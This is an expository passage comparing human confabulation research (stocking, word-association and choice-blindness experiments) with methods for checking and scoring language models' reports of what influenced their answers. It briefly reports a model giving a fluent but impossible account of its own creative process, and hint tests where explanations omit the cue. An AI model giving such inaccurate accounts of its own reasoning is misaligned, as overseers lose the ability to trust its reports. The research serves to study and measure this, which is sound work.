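# Human confabulation about reasons and attention as a benchmark for judging machine self-reports

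## How a self-report is checked and scored

A self-report is a statement that a person or system makes about its own processing, such as why it chose one option over another or what it looked at. People make such statements all the time, and so do language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model will usually give a fluent reply when asked what it based an answer on. The reply is a focus report if it names the parts of the input that the system used or concentrated on. Perfect accuracy seems an unfair standard for a good focus report, because people are often wrong about their own reasons and attention. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people make such errors in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review that psychologists still debate.

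A check that suits one kind of self-report may be useless for another, because self-reports can answer different questions. If a woman picks a flat from a page of adverts, a friend might ask what influenced her choice, where her attention went while she read, or what she noticed. The answers can differ. She may have noticed that the flat stands on a busy road but given the traffic no weight, or spent half a minute on photographs of the kitchen and then decided on the rent. "I focused on the rent" could answer any of the three questions, so careful experimenters distinguish between them when they ask. The prompts in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that take in both pictures and text, separate describing an input from saying that it had an influence.

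### Confabulation

Confabulation is a sincere, plausible account of one's own reasons or attention that is not based on knowledge of them and is often false. Clinicians use the word for a symptom of memory impairment. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes a man with frontal brain damage who says he has been married for four months, though it has been thirty years. When asked how he has four children, he says they are adopted. He has no reliable memory of the facts, so he gives a plausible answer and believes it. Bortolotti mainly discusses everyday confabulation, in which healthy people explain a choice without knowing what caused it.

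Unlike a liar, a confabulator does not know that the statement is false or groundless. A person who forgets once had the information, while a confabulator may never have had it. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, similarly distinguish thoughts that people push out of mind, which can return under the right conditions, from mental processes that introspection cannot reach. Those processes stay hidden even when a person has no motive for hiding them from herself. People who guess usually know that they are guessing and could as easily say "I don't know". A confabulator answers without realising that "I don't know" would have been the right answer.

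Some definitions make falsehood essential to confabulation. Bortolotti rejects them because a person with no access to the relevant evidence can still be right by accident. She imagines three shoppers who each take the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say they chose it because it was the brightest. A researcher who has only their words cannot tell the three apart. Sylvia believed the pair was the brightest and chose it for that reason, so she reports her reason correctly even though the pairs were identical. Roberto confabulates, because he chose the pair for its position on the table. Swati also chose it for its position, but she hears the question as a request for a good reason and isn't trying to name the cause of her choice.

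The word "sincere" is hard to apply to a machine. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, quote a reply in which Google's Gemini model describes its "creative process" for a short poem about elephants. The description includes reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan think the model was most likely imitating the human accounts of writing in its training text. We can call the description a confabulation without deciding whether a model believes anything, because it is plausible and nothing suggests that it came from the process it describes.

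### Introspective access and outside inference

Introspective access is information about one's own processing that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, since a person knows that she is hungry without watching her own behaviour. Outside inference is working out one's own reasons as a stranger could, from behaviour and general beliefs. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) compares introspective access to hearing a song in your head, and outside inference to concluding that there must be one because you have been humming.

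Recalling the reason for a reaction and inferring it from general beliefs may feel the same. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect he only asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, then quickly checked that the people he most disliked were not there. His answer may well be correct, because general beliefs about causes are often true. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to be accurate wherever the real cause is also the obvious one.

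Researchers disagree about how much a machine must do to count as introspecting. Comșa and Shanahan propose a deliberately light definition, on which a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* with the example of a woman whose temperature is taken while she sleeps. When she wakes, the experimenter shows her the reading and she correctly says that she has a fever. Her internal state caused her report through the thermometer, but anyone in the room could have said the same. Song and colleagues therefore require a process that is more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. Their reason is that if a model reads its own output as a stranger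 would, asking it is no better than asking an external evaluator. The light definition may satisfy a user who only wants a true answer, but it is too weak for anyone who hopes to learn from the model what outside checks would miss.

According to neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and people's sense of being aware of things comes from that model. If the theory is right, people can draw on this model to report where their attention went, though it is sketchy and can mislead them. Reports about attention are also interesting in machines, because an AI system may or may not contain a comparable model.

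### Finding out what really mattered

To check a report, a researcher needs a record that does not depend on the reporter's word. For questions about reasons, that record is a measurement of how much a decision changes when someone changes or removes a factor or piece of input.

The oldest way to check people's reports of what influenced them is to vary one factor across groups. Half of the participants read a story with a certain passage in it, the other half read it without the passage, and everyone rates its emotional impact. The difference between the two average ratings is the effect of the passage, which the researcher can compare with how readers say the passage affected them. Nisbett and Wilson relied on this design but conceded a weakness in it. A factor can be necessary for a response without being sufficient, so a participant who insists that something else mattered more may be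 right. Another difficulty is that the design measures an average effect across a group, while each participant reports only on their own response.

Fitting a model to many choices avoids the second problem. Morris and colleagues have each participant make 100 choices between two options, such as two homes to rent, that differ on nine features, such as size and kitchen quality. A computer then searches for the attribute weights (numbers for how strongly each feature sways the choice) that best reproduce that person's decisions. Afterwards, the participant states the weights she thinks she used. The accuracy of the computer's estimates depends on how well the model describes the way the person chooses. Some people weigh and add up all the features, while others take a shortcut and look only at the feature they care about most. Morris and colleagues fit several such strategies to each person,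 and they fault studies from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone weighs and adds up all the features.

To check what people say about their attention, researchers usually use an eye tracker, which records fixations, the brief pauses of the eyes on one spot. They can compare this record with where people say they looked. Fixations are a fairly direct check on where people looked, but a weaker check on what they took in or what affected their decisions. A reader can look at a line without taking it in, or understand it and still not use it in her decision.

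Language models are easier to test than people in one respect, because an experimenter can remove one piece of input and ask the same question again without the model remembering the first run. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) uses such reruns to classify whether a piece of input influenced the answer. For example, if a user's message contains a question and a suggested answer, the model answers once with the suggestion and four times without it. The suggestion counts as influential if the model gives the suggested answer when the suggestion is present and in at most one of the four runs without it. It counts as non-influential if the model does not follow it when it is present, or if the model gives the same answer in at least three of the four runs without it. If the model follows the suggestion and also gives that answer in exactly two of the four runs without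 it, the case is not scored. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which a model's explanation names the factors that changed its answer.

Removal tests can miss information the model used. Zhou and colleagues say their test measures whether the answer depends on a suggestion, not what the model relied on internally, so a suggestion that only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway counts as non-influential. Similarly, if two documents contain the same decisive fact, deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged, in which case a test that removes one piece at a time will class both as irrelevant. If the model names both documents, the test counts two false alarms, though many people would call the report a fair description.

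Replies to yes/no questions can shift sharply when the questions are reworded without changing their meaning, so *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* asks the model what it would answer without a certain input. The experimenter can compare that prediction directly with the answer the model gives once the input is removed. The prompts also state that finding an input irrelevant is a normal outcome, which gives the model an accepted way to say that the input had no influence.

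### Scores and baselines

When a report is a list of things that mattered, two numbers describe it. The hit rate is the share of the factors that mattered which the reporter named. The false-alarm rate is the share of the factors that did not matter which the reporter named all the same. Neither is enough alone, since a reporter who names everything earns a perfect hit rate. Zhou and colleagues combine the two in balanced accuracy:

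balanced accuracy = ½ × (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate)

A model that always claims influence scores 0.50 on this measure, and so does a model that never claims it.

Numerical reports, such as attribute weights, are scored by their correlation with the measured values. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and is 1 when the reported weights rise and fall exactly in step with the measured ones. Because correlation ignores scale, someone who reports every weight at half its true size still gets a perfect score, so it helps that Morris and colleagues also compute the average gap between reported and fitted weights.

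These scores mean little without a comparison. The chance baseline is the score that guessing would earn, and it varies with the task. It is 0.50 for balanced accuracy and averages zero for the correlation of random weights. It is one in six in the method of Morris and colleagues, where a participant has to identify which of six decision strategies she used. But chance is easy to beat, because anyone who knows that tenants care about rent can do better than guessing.

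The observer baseline is the score of an outsider who sees the same evidence and guesses the reporter's reasons. Nisbett and Wilson used it to define awareness, requiring a "verbal report which exceeds in accuracy that obtained from observers" who have a general description of the situation. The difficulty of the test depends on the observers, and a general description gives them little information. Morris and colleagues show each observer all of one participant's choices and pay observers, but not the original participants, a bonus for accuracy. In work on language models, the observer is often a second model given the same prompt and output.

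Researchers can also design the test so that outside inference is useless. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses experiments that use fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples, to give a model random attribute weights. Because the weights are random, the model cannot guess them from common sense about human tastes. The researchers also ask for the weights in a separate conversation, so the model cannot infer them from its earlier choices.

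Even when self-reports are clearly more accurate than observers' guesses, they may not come from introspection. The fine-tuned model may have stored a fact about its preferences during training and retrieved it later, without monitoring any decision as it happened. People can have private theories about themselves too. Morris and colleagues mention a Manhattanite who supposes that she is unusually willing to give up space for location. If self-reports are only as accurate as observers' guesses, introspective access is unproven but not ruled out, because the reporter may have access to something that outsiders happen to guess just as well.

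In an invented example, a language model reads ten facts about a loan applicant and recommends refusal. Removing the facts one at a time, over repeated runs, shows that income, existing debts and postcode mattered. Asked what it focused on, the model names income, existing debts and job title. That gives it two hits out of three and one false alarm out of seven. A bank clerk who sees the ten facts and the refusal, but knows nothing about this model, goes by what usually matters in lending and names the same three facts as the model, so she gets the same score.

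| Who answers (invented) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 2/3 | 1/7 | 0.76 |
| The bank clerk | 2/3 | 1/7 | 0.76 |
| Someone who names three facts at random (average) | 3/10 | 3/10 | 0.50 |
| Someone who names all ten facts | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The model's report is fairly accurate and well above the average for guessing, but a single decision is weak evidence even that the model does better than chance. Three facts picked at random would score at least as well in 22 of the 120 possible draws, or about 18% of the time. The report gives no evidence of introspective access, because the clerk did equally well from general knowledge. If the model had named the postcode instead of the job title, it would have scored three hits and no false alarms, while the clerk would still have had two hits and one false alarm. A lead like that would be hard to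 attribute to outside inference if it held over several hundred decisions, against a clerk who had studied the model's earlier recommendations and was paid for guessing well.

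## The stocking experiment and other classic studies of misreported reasons

The stockings in Bortolotti's example come from a real experiment, probably the best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson laid four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row in a shop and told passers-by it was a consumer survey. Fifty-two people each said which pair was of the best quality and then explained their choice.

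People favoured the right-hand end of the row. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, take the exact shares from Wilson and Nisbett's fuller 1978 report. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. In a group of 52, these percentages correspond to 6, 9, 16 and 21 people, so people chose the rightmost pair 3.5 times as often as the leftmost, slightly less than the "almost four to one" of the 1977 paper.

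People explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they thought they had misunderstood the question or were "dealing with a madman". Nisbett and Wilson found the same preference for the right in a larger study, with 378 people and four different nightgowns. They discovered the effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices with the smell of the garments.

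The experiment does not show that everyone who denied the influence of position was wrong. If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 people would have chosen each pair, and about 26 would have chosen one of the two pairs on the right. Instead 37 did, so position need have changed only about 11 choices. It may have influenced everyone slightly, or it may have determined the choice for a minority, in which case most of the people who denied its influence were right about themselves. Anyone who said that her pair was better made was wrong about the stockings, but, like Bortolotti's Sylvia, she may have been right that this belief led to her choice.

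In a study of word associations, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answers, such as the brand name Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs but almost never cited them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Some of these explanations may have been true, since about half of the students who gave an expected answer would presumably have given it anyway. Nisbett and Wilson therefore estimated how many students each pair had influenced, and compared that number with how many said, when asked directly, that it had influenced them. Across the eight expected answers, the second number ranged from zero to 244% of the first, so the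 students missed some influences completely and reported others far more often than they occurred.

People also name factors that made no difference. In one experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib changed the average rating of the scene's emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, but 86% of the students who had read the description said it increased the impact. In another experiment, students watched a film while someone ran a power saw in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating. Other students watched the film slightly out of focus, which also had no effect, and most of them correctly said so.

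Nisbett and Wilson admit that some of these reports may not have been sincere. The experimenter apologised for the noise, so students may have said it mattered because they thought that answer was expected. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

### A forgotten hint and a divided brain

Much of the 1977 paper reviews older work, including a puzzle that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a laboratory ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People had to tie them together using the poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords lying around the room. They easily found solutions such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and after each one Maier told them to find another. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone had been stuck for several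 minutes, Maier wandered past and casually set a cord in motion. The person typically had the pendulum swinging within 45 seconds.

Maier then asked the solvers how the idea had come to them. One said, "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Slightly less than a third of the solvers mentioned the moving cord, only after persistent questioning, and even they may have been guessing. Before moving the cord, Maier showed some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he had already found to be useless. All of them said the twirling weight had helped and the moving cord had not.

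Perhaps the solvers noticed the moving cord and then forgot it while they were busy with the weight. If so, their answers are evidence of poor memory rather than missing introspective access. Those who credited the twirling weight may have named it because it was the hint they remembered. Maier asked his question immediately after the solution, which left little time for forgetting, but Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can perceive something and respond to it without storing it in memory. To settle the question, an experimenter would have to stop people just after the cord moved and ask what they had seen, which might give the solution away. Whichever explanation is right, anyone who relied on the solvers' accounts would usually have missed what helped them.

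Split-brain patients are a more extreme case, because the part of the brain that speaks may never have received the relevant information. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In a test from the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed such a patient two pictures at once, so that each half of his brain received only one. The left half, which controls speech in most people, received a picture of a chicken's claw, and the right half received a snowy scene. The patient then chose matching pictures from a set, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When the researchers asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

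The patient almost certainly chose the shovel because of the snow, but the half of the brain that produced the answer had not seen the snow. Gazzaniga called the system that produces such explanations the "interpreter", and he believes that it also works in healthy people, explaining actions whose causes it has no access to.

The split-brain reports show that a person can explain an action fluently, and apparently sincerely, when the cause is hidden from the part of the brain that speaks. They cannot show how often this happens in other people. Only a few patients have taken such tests, all after years of epilepsy and major surgery. More importantly, the researchers hid the cause on purpose. In an intact brain, information about the snow would normally have reached the speaking half within a fraction of a second. The patient's error rate in the laboratory depends largely on how many trials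 of this kind the researchers run, so it cannot be used to estimate how often healthy people lack the information they need.

### From shared errors to shared theories

Nisbett and Wilson wanted to explain where mistaken reports come from. They start from two premises, that people often name the wrong causes of what they do, and that observers who only read or heard a description of an experiment name the same causes as its participants. They conclude that both groups draw on the same source. Since the observers have no access to the participants' minds, that source must be general beliefs about causes that everyone has, like those of the man who explained why he enjoyed a party.

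Research by Bibb Latané and John Darley on emergencies fits this account well. People who hear what sounds like an epileptic seizure are less likely to help when more bystanders can hear it too. Latané and Darley asked participants in every way they could think of whether the presence of others had influenced them, and participants persistently said no. Other people, given a description of the experiments, also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference. In the word-association study, observers' guesses about which pairs would work resembled the students' reports, and both were slightly worse than no guide at all to the real effects.

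On its own, the first premise would only weakly support the conclusion, since a faculty that sometimes fails may still work most of the time. The matching errors are better evidence, because two groups are unlikely to make the same mistakes by chance. But they are mainly evidence of what people do when they do not know the cause. A witness who has forgotten a robber's face may describe a typical robber, much as someone who never saw him would, but this does not show that she is guessing when she describes a face she remembers. Nisbett and Wilson make the stronger claim that correct reports come from general beliefs too. To support it, they needed an experiment in which participants and observers were right about the same influences.

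Nisbett and Wilson describe such an experiment, designed by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read the file of an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. Versions of the file differed in whether they made clear that the applicant was attractive, had superb academic results, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident. Some of the women also expected to meet her. They rated how much they liked her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible they thought she was, then reported how each of the five factors had influenced each rating. Observers who had not seen any file answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

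The researchers measured each factor's real influence by how much it changed the average ratings. They expected accurate reports about intelligence, because everyone knows what is supposed to indicate it, and inaccurate reports about the other three judgments. The table gives the correlations Nisbett and Wilson report.

| Judgment | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real influence |
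|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The observers were as accurate as the readers. For the intelligence judgment, their guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the real influences, and for the other three judgments they did about as badly as the readers. This seems to be what we should expect if everyone is consulting the same beliefs.

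The correlations are imprecise because each compares averages for only five factors. A correlation of 0.14 from five points is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.85 and 0.91. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, also object that several studies by Nisbett and his associates used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's data and found what they regard as clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes.

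Averages can also hide private knowledge. Suppose half of the readers like an applicant more because she spills coffee, half like her less by the same amount, and every reader correctly reports whether the spill raised or lowered her opinion. The average influence and the average report are then both zero. An observer who thinks the spill makes no difference will match both averages, though she knows nothing about any individual reader. Nisbett and Bellows's design cannot detect this kind of knowledge, because each woman read only one version of the file and nobody can tell how she would have rated the applicant without the spill.

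Smith and Miller also complain that Nisbett and Wilson's position is impossible to refute. The complaint is partly fair. If an accurate report always counts as a lucky use of general beliefs, accuracy can never be evidence of access. But Nisbett and Wilson did accept that reports more accurate than the observer baseline would be evidence. They also suggested a tougher comparison for experts, in which a stockbroker would state the weights she gives to various facts about a company and the weights a colleague gives them. If her description of the colleague predicted her own choices as well as her description of herself did, her self-report would deserve no special trust.

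Some later comparisons with observers go against the 1977 prediction. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, cite three papers from the 1980s in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did. They conclude that Nisbett and Wilson's claim about observers was far too strong. Morris and colleagues also found that people can accurately report how much weight they give each attribute.

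Nisbett and Wilson would probably reply to such findings that people know facts about themselves that observers don't, such as that they dislike being slapped on the back by strangers. They call this access to "content" as opposed to "process", and they count a person's current sensations and focus of attention as content. On their view, people who cannot say why they chose something may still know what they were attending to. Their scepticism about reasons therefore does not automatically extend to reports about attention, although they took the claim about attention from an earlier list of private knowledge and did not test it.

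### Whether a shopper could have noticed the effect of position

Newell and Shanks, who credit the point to Smith and Miller, think shoppers in the stocking experiment could not be expected to report position as a cause of their choice. They suppose that people looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right, and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. Wilson and Nisbett's 1978 report confirms that people looked in this order. When the pairs are identical, this rule leads to the one on the far right. A shopper who follows it compares quality throughout, so she answers truthfully when she says she chose on quality, and position matters only because it determines the order in which she looks.

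Newell and Shanks compare the shopper to a woman who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced her. To show that shoppers were unaware of the real cause, the interviewers in 1977 needed shoppers to deny that they had compared the pairs in sequence, but the interviewers did not ask about this.

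The explanation is plausible but unproven, and the effect varies. According to Nakajima and colleagues, one attempt to repeat the experiment gave mixed results, and another, with athletic socks, found a preference for the right only when people were short of time. A study of American supermarkets found that shoppers tended to take products from the middle. In Nakajima and colleagues' study of a Japanese university cafeteria, customers took an average of about 66 pairs of chopsticks from the left bin, 86 from the middle and 129 from the right.

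Nakajima and colleagues suspect that people reach for what is nearest to the hand they use. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima and two other colleagues put a blood-pressure cuff on one of each participant's arms, supposedly for medical monitoring, so that the participant would pick goods off a shelf with the other. Participants using their right hand took 62% of their items from the far right, and those using their left took 63% from the far left. Picking up scissors differs from judging the quality of stockings, so this may not explain the 1977 result. But if psychologists cannot agree on why position matters, or even on which position people prefer, a shopper could hardly have worked out the effect of position from general knowledge.

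The shopper could not have observed the effect of position either. Each person in the shop made one choice, and one choice of the rightmost pair looks the same whether or not position caused it. The pattern appears only when someone counts many people's choices, or has one person choose repeatedly while the order changes. Nisbett and Wilson, who had been looking for an effect of smell, discovered it from the totals. At most, the shopper could have noticed how she chose, for example that she worked along the row and that the last pair seemed best.

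*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, takes this argument further by arguing that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment wrongly treat the psychological causes of a decision as what people should be able to introspect, when the proper object of introspection is the process of deciding. It also argues that these readings confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it afterwards. On this view, a shopper can be aware of her own deciding even if she doesn't know what caused it.

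The distinction is sound, but a faithful report of someone's deliberations can still mislead, because when we ask people for their reasons, we often want to know what would have changed their minds. Suppose the shopper would have chosen a different pair if someone had reversed the row. A shopkeeper who takes the shopper's remark that "this one is better made" at face value will order more of the wrong stockings. Sher and Winkielman (2014) defend the broader case for unconscious influences. They agree with Newell and Shanks that much of the evidence depends on poor measures of awareness, but argue that Newell and Shanks understate how much evidence remains. They also think the way the mind is organised makes it likely that people will sometimes use information they cannot report.

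### When people can report their thoughts

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, offer a more general account of when to trust what people say. They accept Nisbett and Wilson's finding that participants in many experiments were no better than observers at identifying what influenced them, but they attribute it to the questions the participants were asked. According to their theory, people can report information that they are attending to and holding in short-term memory. When asked about something they never attended to, people have to infer an answer, which may be wrong. The best reports therefore come from people who think aloud while working on a task. Reports made immediately afterwards can also be good, but they get worse with time and when a researcher asks about a long series of trials at once.

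The theory also explains why some answers are more convincing than others. Ericsson and Simon imagine asking someone whether she solved a problem by breaking it into smaller goals. If she says yes, we learn little, because she could say so without remembering how she solved it. If she immediately names particular goals that are relevant to the problem and fit the other evidence, her answer is much harder to explain unless she remembers them.

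The theory predicts most of the failures in the classic studies. The shoppers attended to the stockings and probably gave no thought to their place in the row, so they never had the information they needed to answer a question about position. The helpers in Latané and Darley's experiments knew that others were present, but they could not have held in mind the effect of those others on their own behaviour. Maier's solvers are harder to classify, because nobody knows whether they attended to the moving cord. A solver who was thinking aloud might have remarked on the cord as it moved and still not have realised that it gave her the idea.

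That last difficulty applies to thinking aloud in general. A recording of someone's thoughts shows what she considered, and in what order, but a thought can pass through her mind without affecting her decision. Nisbett and Wilson make a similar point about the professor's monkeys. He may well have pictured them, and the image may have helped, but picturing them was not the process that solved the problem.

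The psychologist Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, trains people to describe what they were experiencing when a beeper sounded, without asking them why. He notes that Nisbett and Wilson conceded that people might report their mental processes accurately if someone interrupted them in the middle, told them in advance to pay attention and coached them, but dismissed such procedures as "ecologically meaningless". Hurlburt accuses them of drawing a conclusion about all mental processes from a few kinds of experiment. He is also less impressed by thinking aloud than Ericsson and Simon are, because his participants sometimes took half an hour to describe a single second of experience. He does not claim to have proved that their descriptions were accurate, and a private experience is harder to check against an independent record than a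 choice is.

### The classic studies as a benchmark

These studies don't establish how often people are wrong about their reasons, so they can't show that a machine that is often wrong is no worse than a person. Nisbett and Wilson say that they chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong. They add that their expectations about individual factors were mostly mistaken, since many things they thought would influence people had no effect, and several they thought would have no effect did. This makes the studies look less rigged, but it doesn't make them a fair sample of everyday decisions. A fair sample would include ordinary cases that nobody runs experiments on, such as a man who stops at a red light and says that he stopped because of the light.

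The studies can supply a list of conditions in which human reports tend to fail. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people go wrong when the real cause is hard to notice or seems unlikely, when a more plausible candidate is available, and when time has passed since the event. They expect people to have particular trouble recognizing the influence of the order in which they see things, the setting in which they make a judgment, and things that failed to happen, such as a stranger not smiling. An experimenter can reproduce several of these conditions for a language model. The hint tests that researchers now run on models resemble Maier's experiment because a cue changes the answer and researchers check whether the explanation mentions it. Experiments that secretly swap the option a person chose also create conditions in which errors are likely, so they need the same care.

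A fair comparison would give people and machines the same task and the same question, and would not require either to report something it had no way of knowing. Asking a model after a single answer whether the order of the options mattered is as unreasonable as asking the shopper. If the model has access to its answers to the same options in several orders, it has evidence the shopper lacked, and we can expect more of it.

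Nisbett and Bellows's results show that a single figure for human accuracy would depend heavily on the choice of questions. The same women, reading the same kind of file, gave reports that correlated with the real influences at 0.94 for intelligence and −0.31 for liking. The average correlation over the four judgments is 0.22. If the researchers had asked about liking and three qualities as well defined as intelligence, and the women had reported equally well on all three, the average would have been 0.63.

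## Secretly swapped choices in people and language models

The stocking experiment could not show whether position had influenced any particular shopper. In 2005, researchers based mainly at Lund University in Sweden published an experiment that can show when an individual's stated reasons cannot be right. They let people choose between two options, secretly handed them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Someone who answers without objecting is explaining a choice they did not make. The researchers called this choice blindness, though most of the experiments record only whether people report the swap, not whether they notice it.

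### The card trick

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) recruited 120 people for what they described as a study of choice and facial attractiveness. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. Each participant judged 15 pairs and, for six of them, explained their choice while looking at the photograph they had received.

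Three of the six trials were tricks. The experimenter had hidden a second card, showing the other face, behind each photograph. He slid the hidden card across and used his sleeve to cover the one the participant had pointed to. The faces were out of sight for about two seconds.

Two people noticed the trick because the experimenter performed it badly. The other 118 went through 354 swaps in total and reacted to 46 of them (13%) at the time. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. People reported more swaps when they had unlimited time, but no more than 27% even when the two faces were also relatively dissimilar.

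Afterwards, the researchers interviewed the participants with increasingly revealing questions, starting with whether anything had seemed odd. Later they revealed the trick, and anyone who then claimed to have noticed it could look through her cards and pick out the false ones. The researchers counted correct picks even from people who also picked genuine cards. With these late reports included, the total came to at most 26%. The opening question alone would have added only one report.

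Participants had no reason to check their cards, and Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would spot the swaps if told to look for them. The 13% detection rate therefore applies to trusting people who are busy with something else. Inattention to the pictures is a less likely explanation, because in an earlier version with 18 people, an eye tracker confirmed that participants looked at the pictures before and after choosing, and they still reported only 37% of the swaps, including late reports.

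### Reasons for choices people did not make

Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations to be just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others, although the researchers had expected people to struggle to justify a face they had rejected. People were slightly more likely to question their own motives after a swap, but they did so in only 5% of cases.

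Some explanations could only refer to the card in the participant's hand, as when someone who had chosen a blonde praised the dark hair of the woman on the card. Others could only refer to the original choice, such as a remark about a smile when the woman on the card looked solemn. Most could refer to either face because they mentioned features everyone has, such as eyes or a nose.

*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) looked for subtler differences. The researchers ran the experiment with 80 new people, who reported 27.5% of the swaps in total. After leaving those out, they compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones. Some participants answered in about 20 words. The experimenter encouraged the rest to talk for up to a minute, and they averaged 97 words.

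The researchers counted hedges such as "I suppose", pauses, laughter, pronouns and many other features that might indicate uncertainty, mental effort or lying. Two of about fifty comparisons were statistically significant. In the longer answers, people explaining a real choice used slightly more nouns (8.9% of words against 7.8%) and more positive adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%). Fifty comparisons would produce two or three such results by chance. Neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005, though those were short. The same methods found more than twenty differences between men's and women's answers, so they were able to detect some differences.

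This similarity in how fluently people explain false and real choices has encouraged the radical conclusion that they may make up their reasons for real choices too. Johansson and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for further experiments, and say they would have preferred clear differences, which could have helped them recognise confabulation elsewhere. Their comparison cannot confirm the hypothesis, because it measures how people talk, and a true explanation of a choice between faces may sound just like an invented one. For example, a participant might say "she has nice eyes" because that was her reason for choosing the woman, or because she is describing the card in her hand.

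### Jam, tea and embarrassed participants

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, used the method in a Swedish supermarket, where they posed as consultants checking the quality of the jam and tea. About 180 shoppers tasted two jams and smelled two teas, choosing one of each. They then tried the one they had chosen again and explained their choice. The jars had a lid and a compartment at each end, so a researcher could swap the contents by turning the jar over. The researchers swapped only the jam or only the tea for each shopper.

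Shoppers objected at once to about 14% of the swaps. The detection rate rose to about a third when the researchers also counted shoppers who later said they had noticed, and those who had only remarked that the second sample seemed stronger, sweeter or otherwise different. Even for cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, shoppers detected no more than half of the swaps. The researchers promised half of the shoppers their chosen product as a gift, expecting this to make them more careful. The promise made no difference for jam, and for tea, those promised a gift detected fewer swaps than the others, 20% against 46%.

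Moore and Haggard (2006), in a commentary on the face experiments, suggested that participants may suspect a swap but not want to admit it to the experimenter. They also thought the choices were too unimportant for us to learn much from them. If someone hardly cares which face she picked, it is easier to find a reason for the new one than to insist that something went wrong. They proposed testing moral decisions, or warning participants that they would sometimes not get what they chose.

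The Lund researchers replied that many of the nearly 500 people they had tested by then were "utterly surprised" to learn of the swaps. In 2005, before revealing the trick, they had described such an experiment to participants who had voiced no suspicion. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% thought they would have noticed. The researchers thought it would be odd for people who had noticed the swaps and were hiding it to say this.

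The participants' surprise is better evidence that they missed the swap than the fact that 84% said they would notice one. A participant who had noticed and kept quiet could honestly say that too. It is harder to believe that many people faked astonishment, but the researchers don't report how many were astonished, so a good share of the others may still have noticed and kept quiet.

### Noticing a swap without reporting it

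Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for these silent participants in two experiments. In the first, 41 people saw pairs of colour photographs and judged which picture in each pair had the higher rating in a photography contest. In the second, 23 people chose between black-and-white portraits of women. A computer swapped the pictures in eight of 30 trials, showing the rejected one for five seconds before the participant had to explain the choice. Meanwhile, an eye tracker measured pupil size, which increases with surprise. At the end, the researchers revealed that there had been swaps and asked each participant to pick them out from a sheet showing all the pairs.

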